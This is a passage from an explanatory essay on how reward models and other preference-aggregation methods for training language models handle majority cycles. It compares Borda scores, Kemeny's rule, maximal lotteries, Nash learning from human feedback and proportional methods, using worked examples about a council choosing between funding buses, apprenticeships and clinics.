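The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and always increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

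According to Halpern and colleagues, the central condition in this proof comes from a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. He assumed that the formula correctly described the probabilities. The theorem holds without that assumption, so it also applies when majority preferences form a cycle.

If the developer draws each policy in the running example equally often, the Borda scores are 0.53 for buses, 0.52 for apprenticeships and 0.45 for clinics. Buses come first, although 65% of residents prefer apprenticeships to buses. The best-fit rewards are about 0.34 for buses, 0.27 for apprenticeships and 0 for clinics, which imply the following shares.

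| Preference | Actual share of residents | Share implied by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeships over buses | 65% | 48% |
| Buses over clinics | 75% | 58% |
| Clinics over apprenticeships | 60% | 43% |

None of the three groups holds the reward model's ranking (buses, apprenticeships, clinics). That ranking goes against two of the three majorities, while another ranking (apprenticeships, buses, clinics) would go against only one. If residents choose between two policies at a time and each pair comes up equally often, the reward model's ranking agrees with their choices exactly half the time, no better than chance.

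The later training can turn this narrow lead into a near-certain recommendation. Suppose the language model recommends each policy a third of the time before this training. With β = 1, it recommends buses 38% of the time, apprenticeships 35% and clinics 27%. With β = 10, the figures are 65%, 33% and 2%. With β = 50, it recommends buses 97% of the time.

There is a reasonable case for choosing buses, which are the last choice of only 25% of residents, compared with 35% for apprenticeships and 40% for clinics. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour widely acceptable responses over divisive ones, although critics object that this can reward bland answers. But a developer should make that choice deliberately, and the case is weaker if buses win only because of how the developer sampled the comparisons.

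A reward model can contradict a majority even when there is no cycle, so such a contradiction doesn't prove that a cycle exists. Suppose 55% of people rank three options A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats both of the others by 55% to 45%, so it is the Condorcet winner. But if every pair is drawn equally often, B's Borda score is 0.65 and A's is 0.53, because everyone prefers B to C. Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some set of rewards respects all the majorities here, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts B above A.

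### How the choice of comparisons can decide the winner

Borda scores depend on how often the developer draws each response. The table shows the scores in the running example under three plans for collecting data, with the residents' preferences the same in each.

| Draws of apprenticeships, buses and clinics | Apprenticeships | Buses | Clinics | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.45 | Buses |
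| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.37 | Apprenticeships |
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 | Clinics |

In the second plan, for example, the score for apprenticeships is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.57. Apprenticeships gain because they beat buses, which now appear in most comparisons. In any cycle of three, a developer can put any option first by including the option it beats in enough of the comparisons.

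This could easily happen by accident, because developers often get the responses from the language model itself. If the model already recommends buses 60% of the time and each of the other policies 20% of the time, comparisons between its responses will follow the second plan. Training then moves the model towards apprenticeships. If the developer repeats the process after apprenticeships have become common, clinics may come first, since they beat apprenticeships.

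Near-duplicates have the same effect. Suppose the developer collects five responses and draws each equally often. Three recommend buses in slightly different words, one recommends apprenticeships and one recommends clinics. If residents see no difference between the three bus responses, the scores are the same as with the 20%, 60%, 20% plan, so adding two rewordings of the bus response is enough to move buses out of first place.

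Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. In this example, the three bus responses would together count as one, which would put buses first again. But the developer would still have to choose how to measure similarity between responses, and a different measure could produce different weights.

Leaving out a comparison altogether can have an even larger effect. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) consider three groups with the same rankings as in the running example. If the data contain comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but none of A with C, the fitted reward model ranks A first, B second and C third. The paper says that all labelers prefer A to B and B to C, but majorities are enough to produce this ranking. Leaving out a different pair can put B or C first.

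With the running example's percentages, the reward model can match any two comparisons exactly, but the share it then implies for the third is far from the residents' actual preferences.

| Missing comparison | Fitted ranking | Implied share for the missing comparison | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics and apprenticeships | Apprenticeships, buses, clinics | 85% prefer apprenticeships to clinics | 40% |
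| Apprenticeships and buses | Buses, clinics, apprenticeships | 82% prefer buses to apprenticeships | 35% |
| Buses and clinics | Clinics, apprenticeships, buses | 74% prefer clinics to buses | 25% |

In each case, the reward model fits the available data perfectly. Testing it on any number of new labels for the same two pairs wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Reducing the labels to a majority vote

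Halpern and colleagues explain that if developers reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, the fit instead follows the Copeland rule. This rule ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win.

In the running example, each policy wins one contest and loses one. With even draws, all three get the same reward, so training doesn't change how often the language model recommends each policy. If it already recommended buses most often, it still will, but this tendency won't have come from the residents.

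The three options tie only when they are drawn equally often. Under the 20%, 60%, 20% plan, the other response is buses 60% of the time. Apprenticeships beat buses, so their score rises to 0.70, while buses score 0.50 and clinics 0.30. The developer therefore still influences the result, even when the labels follow the majority.

Majority labels have an advantage when there is no cycle. In the example where 55% rank A first, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the reward model ranks them as the majorities do. If there are no ties and every pair is drawn equally often, majority labels also put every member of the top cycle above every option outside it. Each member beats all the outsiders, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders, so every member has more wins than any outsider.

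Collecting only one label per pair has much the same effect, because that label is the pair's only vote. If a different random resident judges each of the three pairs in the running example, the three labels usually form a ranking. The reward model then follows that ranking, even though other residents might have produced a different one.

### How real reward models differ from the ideal case

In practice, a reward model can't assign each response a reward independently of the others. It is usually a neural network that turns each response into a list of features, called an embedding, and calculates the reward from those. Responses with similar features get similar rewards. This lets the model score responses that nobody has judged, but it can also break the link between rewards and Borda scores.

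Halpern and colleagues report a theorem showing that a reward model of this kind can go against a unanimous preference. Suppose three responses are 200, 100 and 1,000 words long, and everyone prefers them in that order. If the reward is a multiple of length, the best fit gives shorter responses higher rewards, because the two comparisons with the 1,000-word response outweigh the comparison between the other two. The reward model therefore ranks the 100-word response above the 200-word one, even though everyone prefers the longer of the two. Real reward models use many features, so they are less likely to make such an obvious mistake, but the same kind of conflict can occur among those features.

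The embedding also affects whether the reward model's training data contains a cycle it can represent as three distinct options. If the model's features don't distinguish buses from clinics, perhaps because both policies expand an existing public service, it must give them the same reward. This leaves two distinguishable options, which can't form a cycle, and apprenticeships come first because they get 52.5% support on average against the other two policies. If a better embedding separates buses from clinics, the cycle appears in the comparisons and, with even draws, buses come first.

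Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts labels than the true shares would, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost arises when no single set of rewards fits the remaining comparisons. If the embedding doesn't distinguish buses from clinics, the excess loss for comparisons between different policies is about 0.065, all of it embedding loss. If it distinguishes all three policies, the excess loss is about 0.058, all of it agreement cost. Always predicting an even split would give an excess loss of 0.066, so even the best reward model improves on that by only about 12%.

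Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses. As the embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which the paper presents as a trade-off. But if a more detailed embedding keeps all the information in a simpler one, it can't make the best possible fit worse, because the reward model can ignore the extra detail. The total may therefore have risen at higher levels of detail because of how the rewards were fitted, rather than as an unavoidable result of adding detail. The results are more useful as a warning that a low agreement cost may only mean that the reward model can't distinguish the options.

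A high agreement cost can also occur without a cycle. Dong and colleagues measure inconsistency by adding up the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), around three responses, where p is the share who prefer each response to the next. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the sum must be zero. In the running example, it is 0.62 + 1.10 + 0.41 = 2.12. Suppose instead that 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C. The sum is then 2.20, slightly higher than in the running example, although the majorities rank A first, B second and C third. These shares don't fit the formula, but a reward model can still rank the responses in that order.

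Dong and colleagues extend their analysis to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, so each response has an implicit reward and the same problem remains. (Other methods train directly on the pairwise preferences and don't assume that every response has a reward.)

### How an auditor can find a hidden cycle

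An auditor needs the original pairwise labels to find the cycle. The reward model's scores always form a ranking, perhaps with ties, so checking them for contradictions would reveal no cycles, regardless of what the labelers preferred.

The labels must include all three comparisons for the same prompt. If one is missing, the auditor should ask labelers for it rather than rely on the reward model's prediction. Each comparison also needs enough labels. With ten labels per pair from independent random residents, the full cycle in the running example would appear only 44% of the time.

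If the data contain only one label for each pair of responses, the auditor can group the responses by the policy they recommend and pool the labels. For instance, every comparison between a response recommending buses and one recommending clinics would count as a vote between those two policies. This works only if people are mainly judging the recommendation. If the bus responses are better written, the pooled labels may reflect a preference for the writing rather than the policy.

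If the developer kept only the majority labels, an auditor can still see a cycle, because the labels show which response won each comparison. But the auditor can't tell a narrow majority from a large one, and so can't judge how easily sampling error could have produced the cycle. Developers should therefore keep the individual labels, along with a record of who gave them and how often each response appeared.

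An auditor can also compare the labels with the reward model's predictions. In the running example with even draws, the reward model underestimates support for apprenticeships over buses, for buses over clinics and for clinics over apprenticeships by 16.7 percentage points each. The errors are equal because the condition in the proof of the Borda theorem requires each policy's average predicted support to match its actual average. If the reward model underestimates support for apprenticeships against buses, it must overestimate it against clinics by the same amount, and the same holds for the other two policies. Such errors show that the rewards don't fit the comparisons, but they can also occur without a cycle, so the auditor still has to check the majorities themselves.

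The auditor can also refit the reward model with different weights on the responses. If another reasonable weighting changes which response comes first, the developer shouldn't present the original result simply as what people prefer. The top response can change even without a cycle. In the example with a 55% majority, B comes first when all three options appear equally often, but A comes first if C is rare enough.

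*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) suggests using conditions from voting theory to audit systems that learn from people's preferences. An auditor could, for example, check whether the reward model ever goes against a unanimous preference, or whether adding a reworded copy of one response changes the order of the others. These tests can reveal problems in how the reward model combines preferences, but the auditor would have to check the labels to find out whether the preferences themselves form a cycle.

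## How to choose an answer when majorities form a cycle

A council that finds a real cycle among its three policies still has to fund one of them. Several rules will produce an answer, but in the running example some choose apprenticeships, one chooses buses and others choose at random. Which rule makes sense depends partly on why the residents' answers conflict.

### Error or disagreement

Suppose all the residents want the policy that creates the most jobs and differ only in their guesses about which one that is. The three policies then have a true ranking, and the cycle comes from mistaken guesses. Condorcet saw voting this way. He assumed that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong about any pair of options, and he looked for the ranking that the votes best support. In 1988 the American game theorist Peyton Young showed that if the voters' judgements about pairs are also independent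 and equally likely to be right, the ranking that makes the votes most probable is the one that agrees with the most individual judgements.

In the running example, 100 residents make 300 judgements about the three pairs. The ranking apprenticeships, buses, clinics agrees with 180 of them, and the ranking buses, clinics, apprenticeships agrees with 170. If people are right 60% of the time, each extra agreement makes the votes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable. With ten extra agreements, the votes are about 58 times as probable if the first ranking is correct as they are if the second is.

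But the votes fit both rankings badly. If the true ranking were apprenticeships, buses, clinics, about 60 of the 100 residents should prefer apprenticeships to clinics. Only 40 do, and chance would produce a number that low less than once in 10,000 surveys. About 24 residents should also have given circular answers, and none did. So a clear cycle in a large population is evidence that people aren't making independent errors about a shared question. Young's method returns a ranking without detecting this.

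The residents may instead agree about what each policy would do but disagree about whether young people, commuters or patients should come first. If this difference in values causes the cycle, there may be no hidden ranking to recover. A rule can then only divide influence among people who want different things, so it should be judged by how fairly it does that.

Many decisions involve both kinds of conflict. The council could separate them by asking specialists what each policy would achieve, sharing the answers with residents, and then asking residents to rank the policies again. If the cycle disappears, error probably caused it. If it remains among well-informed residents, the council should treat it as a disagreement.

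### Whether the majorities can all be right

If "better than" is transitive, the three majorities in a cycle can't all be right about which policy is better for the city. But a consistent majority ranking can be wrong too, since at most one of the six possible rankings is correct. A ranking that exactly reverses the true order is wrong about every pair, whereas a three-way cycle always matches the true order on one or two pairs. Removing a cycle therefore makes the answers consistent but not necessarily more accurate, and overriding a majority that was right makes them less accurate.

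Some philosophers, including Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, deny that "better than" is always transitive. One of their arguments uses a series of pains that starts with a period of torture. Each later pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts much longer, so it seems worse. Yet the mild ache at the end of the series may seem better than the torture, however long the ache lasts. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what comparative words like "better" mean. If Rachels and Temkin are right, some cycles may contain no mistake, but the council would still need a way to choose.

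The majorities also don't contradict each other if each resident is saying which policy would help them personally. It can be true that 65% of residents would gain more from apprenticeships than from buses, 75% more from buses than from clinics, and 60% more from clinics than from apprenticeships. Developers of opinion-matching models should therefore record whether people were asked about the public good or their own interests.

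### What each rule does in the running example

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Override the weakest majority | Apprenticeships, buses, clinics |
| Kemeny's rule | Apprenticeships, buses, clinics |
| Borda scores | Buses, apprenticeships, clinics |
| Maximal lottery | Apprenticeships 50%, clinics 30%, buses 20% |
| A random resident's favourite | Apprenticeships 40%, buses 35%, clinics 25% |
| Two-thirds majority for any change | Apprenticeships or buses stay if already in place; buses replace clinics |
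| Report the top cycle | All three, with no winner |

### Overriding the weakest majority

The weakest majority in the cycle is the 60% who prefer clinics to apprenticeships. Overriding it leaves the ranking apprenticeships, buses, clinics. Several well-known methods do this in different ways:

- Minimax chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Apprenticeships lose by 20 percentage points, buses by 30 and clinics by 50.
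- Ranked pairs accepts the majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts buses over clinics and apprenticeships over buses, then skips clinics over apprenticeships.
- The Schulze method compares chains of majorities, each as strong as its weakest link. The chain from apprenticeships through buses to clinics has a strength of 30 points, which exceeds the 20 points in the other direction.

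Todd and Volić note that these methods all choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. They also all choose the same winner in a cycle of three options without tied margins. With four or more options, they can disagree.

Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, chooses the same ranking as Young's method. It scores each ranking by adding up the percentages of people who agree with its pairwise comparisons, and the highest score wins. The ranking apprenticeships, buses, clinics scores 65 + 75 + 40 = 180 points. Buses, clinics, apprenticeships scores 170, and the other four rankings score 150 or less.

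These rules can be justified without assuming that a true ranking exists. Any choice goes against some majority, and choosing apprenticeships goes against the smallest one. If the conflict does come from error, the smallest majority is also the most likely to be mistaken.

However, a duplicate option can change the winner under Kemeny's rule. Suppose someone submits the clinic plan twice under different names and residents see no difference between the copies. If we leave out the comparison between the copies, ranking buses first, then both clinic plans, then apprenticeships now scores 305 points. Ranking apprenticeships first, then buses, then both clinic plans scores 295, so buses win. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method still choose apprenticeships. Kemeny's rule is also hard to compute for long lists, since 20 options can be ranked in more than two billion billion ways.

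Under all these rules, a person can also sometimes get a better result by not taking part. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options, this is true of any rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner when one exists. Even so, ranked pairs or the Schulze method is a sensible default when a decision needs one firm answer from a known list of options.

Methods that use the margins don't always choose apprenticeships. In Todd and Volić's own method, BallotRank, an imaginary person repeatedly moves from an option to one that beats it, but sometimes stays put, especially at options with large wins. An option's score is the share of time this person spends there. For 100 residents, without the random jumps that the method usually adds, buses score 33.5%, apprenticeships 33.4% and clinics 33.1%. The scores are close because the method counts defeats in votes but gives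 each option's wins a weight below one. With more residents, the scores would be even closer, so BallotRank gives little guidance in a cycle like this.

### Borda scores

A reward model fitted to evenly sampled comparisons ranks options by Borda score, which means many developers use the Borda rule without choosing it. In the running example, this rule ranks buses narrowly ahead of apprenticeships.

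Young found that, under the error reading, the option with the highest Borda score is the most likely to be the best if people's judgements are barely better than chance. For the 100 residents in the running example, this holds only if people are right less than about 50.5% of the time. If they are right more often, apprenticeships are more likely to be the best, provided that all six rankings were equally likely beforehand.

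Borda scores also favour options that few people strongly oppose. But an option that a majority ranks first can still lose, and adding duplicate options can change the winner. Borda scores therefore work best when the list of options is fixed and has no duplicates, and when broad acceptability matters more than agreeing with the majority on each pair.

### The maximal lottery

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other option or distribution beats on expected margin. In the running example, it chooses apprenticeships with a probability of 50%, buses with 20% and clinics with 30%. To check this, multiply each probability by the chosen option's margin against a fixed rival and add up the results:

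against apprenticeships: 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−30) + 0.3 × 20 = 0

against buses: 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × (−50) = 0

against clinics: 0.5 × (−20) + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 0 = 0

Any other lottery is a mixture of these three options, so the expected margin against it is also zero. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Apprenticeships get the highest probability because buses beat clinics by the largest margin.

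If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. If the options form a balanced cycle, the lottery gives each the same probability. Adding exact copies of an option doesn't change the total probability of choosing that option or one of its copies. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports that the lottery is the only rule of its kind that meets versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to random choice.

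But gaining support can reduce an option's chances. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the lottery's weaknesses. Suppose that 10% of the residents, all from the group that puts clinics first, had ranked buses above apprenticeships. Apprenticeships would then beat buses by only 10 percentage points and have a 62.5% probability of being chosen. If those residents moved apprenticeships above buses, the margin would rise to 30 points, but the probability would fall to 50%. The extra support only widens the lead of apprenticeships over buses, which shifts probability to clinics.

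The lottery also does not protect minorities when there is a winner. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two options, it chooses that option every time, and a tiny change in opinion can make it choose the other every time.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model to approximate the maximal lottery. It uses a preference model that takes two responses and predicts what share of people prefer each one, instead of giving each response a score. The preference model can represent a cycle because it can predict majorities of 65%, 75% and 60% for the three steps.

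The language model is then trained against a rival, usually a version of itself. Both write responses to the same prompt, the preference model predicts which one people would prefer, and training makes winning responses more likely. If the model recommends buses too often, a rival can win by recommending apprenticeships, so training makes the model recommend buses less often. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its responses. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery when nothing else restricts the model. In practice, training also penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

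Pásztor and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary training on a reward model, starting from the same small language model. Responses from the Nash-trained version won 61% of the comparisons. The researchers used a preference model to pick the winners, so this is only indirect evidence about what people would prefer.

A stronger argument for the method is its guarantee on welfare. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suppose that each user values every response somewhere between 0 and 1. When users compare two responses, they usually choose the one they value more, and a number β measures how reliably they do so. With β = 1, someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the better one 73% of the time. With β = 5, the figure is 99.3%. Given enough comparisons, the average value that users get is at least this share of the best possible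 average:

(2/β) × (1 − e^(−β))/(1 + e^(−β))

This is 92% for β = 1 and 39% for β = 5.

The proof relies on the fact that the lottery, by definition, doesn't lose on average to any other distribution, including the one with the highest average value. The curve that turns differences in value into choices lies between straight lines, so a limit on how often the lottery loses also limits how far its average value can fall below the highest.

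Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee more if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at about 0.01. With β = 5, users then split evenly on every pair. The special response has about two and a half times the average value of any other, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from the others. For the Borda rule, they prove a guarantee of only the square of the figure above, or about 16% for β = 5. Reward-model training can do much worse when it must also keep the language model close to its original behaviour.

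The guarantee weakens as people's choices become more reliable, because reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. It disappears if everyone always chooses what they prefer, as the residents in the running example do. Suppose that residents who favour buses value them at 1 and everything else at almost 0, while all the other residents hardly care about any option. Funding buses would give an average value of about 0.35. The lottery chooses buses only 20% of the time, so it would give about 0.07, while the rules that choose apprenticeships outright would give almost 0.

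A method that does well on average can still serve some groups poorly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person and trained a single Nash lottery for everyone. On average, the best fixed mixture of coffees for the worst-served group would have given that group 1.28 times the value it actually got. The ratio was 1.12 when coffees were chosen at random and 1.08 with a method that adapts to people's groups. The researchers chose the groups partly by judgement after seeing some of the data, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other groups. A council that can fund only one policy for everyone also can't use a group-based method.

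Halpern and colleagues also warn that adding a near-duplicate of a response can shift the lottery, however similar the two are. Suppose two responses are exactly tied, so any mixture of them is a maximal lottery. If someone adds a reworded version of one, and very slightly more people prefer the new version to each of the originals, the new version is a Condorcet winner and gets 100% of the probability. In a clear cycle like the running example, a slightly better rewording of the bus response would take the original's 20% but leave the total for buses about the same.

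Users also get different answers to the same question. If two residents each ask the model which policy to fund, there is a 62% chance that it will recommend different ones. This may not matter if they want ideas for an essay, but it would be hard to defend if a hospital used the model to decide which patients to treat first. A lottery for public decisions should therefore be drawn once, openly, and everyone should get the same answer.

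### Answers in proportion to the population

Another option, called random dictatorship, is to pick a person at random and choose their favourite answer. A model does this if it answers every question as one randomly chosen resident. This rule gives every group influence in proportion to its size, and nobody can gain by misreporting their favourite.

Kim and colleagues point out that pairwise data don't always contain enough information to apply it. If half of a population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The pairwise data are therefore identical, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second.

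Kim and colleagues' method works out which population shares are consistent with the comparisons and keeps the model's answers close to them. Everyone who puts a policy first must prefer it to each rival, so the policy's share of first choices can't exceed its lowest support in any comparison. In the running example, that limit is 40% for apprenticeships, 35% for buses and 25% for clinics. The shares must add up to 100%, and the limits do too, so each policy's share must equal its limit. The method also has a setting that moves the answers gradually from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner.

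Proportional methods have a drawback, which is that they don't count second choices. Suppose 45% of people rank three options left, middle, right, another 45% rank them right, middle, left, and 10% rank the middle first. The middle option beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, but a proportional method would choose it only 10% of the time. Proportional methods also give some probability to every option that anyone ranks first, including harmful ones. They suit questions where a range of views is useful in itself, once a developer has removed unacceptable answers.

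Developers can also train several reward models, each representing one consistent point of view, that together reproduce the population's split on every pair of answers. In the running example, three reward models with the three groups' rankings and weights of 40%, 35% and 25% would match the residents' preferences exactly, which no single reward model can do. When several populations could have produced the same comparisons, as in Kim and colleagues' problem, more than one set of models may fit. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person instead of one can be enough to identify the groups.

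A set of reward models preserves the cycle without resolving it. The developer still has to decide whether to sample from the models, show an answer from each, look for a consensus statement or let users choose the model closest to their own views. But the developer can make this decision openly and change it without collecting new data.

### Offering several answers or reporting the cycle

A model that advises people can sometimes report the cycle instead of naming one winner. It could list that most residents prefer apprenticeships to buses, buses to clinics, and clinics to apprenticeships, and give the size of each majority. This rules out options outside the top cycle without overriding anyone's preference or hiding a decision. It is the best response when a person or an elected body will make the final choice.

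The top cycle can include options that nobody should choose. For example, it includes the clinic plan from the worse contractor because that plan still beats apprenticeships, even though every resident prefers the original clinic plan. The uncovered set excludes the worse contractor's plan. The top cycle is also of little help when options can vary freely on several issues, because it may include almost all the options.

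If people can choose for themselves, the model can offer a short list. With a list of apprenticeships and buses, only 25% of residents would prefer clinics to both. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, by Pásztor and colleagues, trains a model to offer answers one at a time. The model first gives the answer that does best against its strongest rival. Each time the user asks for another, it gives one that beats the last. In the running example, it would offer apprenticeships, then clinics, then buses, so every resident would see their favourite within three answers. Three independent draws from the maximal lottery would show only about 69% of residents their favourite.

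*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also studies models that offer several answers, and proves that repeated sampling from a Nash-trained model doesn't meet the paper's standard for satisfying users as the number of answers grows. One reason is that if 51% of people prefer one answer to every other, the lottery always gives that answer, so ten samples will all be the same.

A list of answers works for questions on which each user can act separately, such as how to word a letter, but it only postpones the decision when the same policy must apply to everyone.

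### Requiring a larger majority

A council with an existing policy can keep it unless a large enough majority supports a particular replacement. In the running example, any threshold between 60% and 65% breaks the cycle. Apprenticeships can then replace buses and buses can replace clinics, but clinics can't replace apprenticeships. Caplin and Nalebuff's 64% threshold falls within this range, though their result depends on conditions this population doesn't meet.

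If each person's ranking is consistent, requiring more than two thirds of people to prefer one answer over another rules out every cycle of three answers. Ruling out longer cycles requires a higher threshold, because each answer can beat the next with 75% support in a cycle of four and 90% in a cycle of ten.

With a high threshold, the result depends on which policy the council already has. If a change requires a two-thirds majority, an existing bus policy stays in place even though 65% of residents prefer apprenticeships. The rule is reasonable for constitutions and other decisions that are hard to reverse. It is much harder to defend if the existing policy is unjust, and it doesn't determine a choice when there is no existing policy.

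### Cycles and permanent minorities

The political scientist Nicholas Miller, who proposed the uncovered set, argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) that cycles can make democracy more stable. If the same majority wins every vote, the minority has little reason to accept the system. When majorities cycle, the losers of a vote can always find a different majority that would overturn the result, which gives them a reason to keep taking part.

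This counts against applying the same rule repeatedly to a conflict of values. If the council funds apprenticeships every year because the majority against them is the smallest, the 35% of residents who rank apprenticeships last lose every year. A widely used model that always gives the same ranking could have a similar effect, since it would favor the same group every time even though no option beats every other by a majority.

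The council could instead rotate its funding. Over ten years, the maximal lottery's proportions would give apprenticeships five years, clinics three and buses two. Dividing the years in proportion to first choices would give apprenticeships about four, buses three or four and clinics two or three. Either plan funds every group's favourite some of the time.

Miller's argument works only if losers get another chance that is worth having. A council can move money between services later, though frequent changes waste some of it, but it can't easily dismantle a tram line after a year. A patient who loses priority for a transplant may not live until the next decision. The argument also doesn't apply to a minority that is outvoted by the same majority on every question, because those majorities don't form a cycle.
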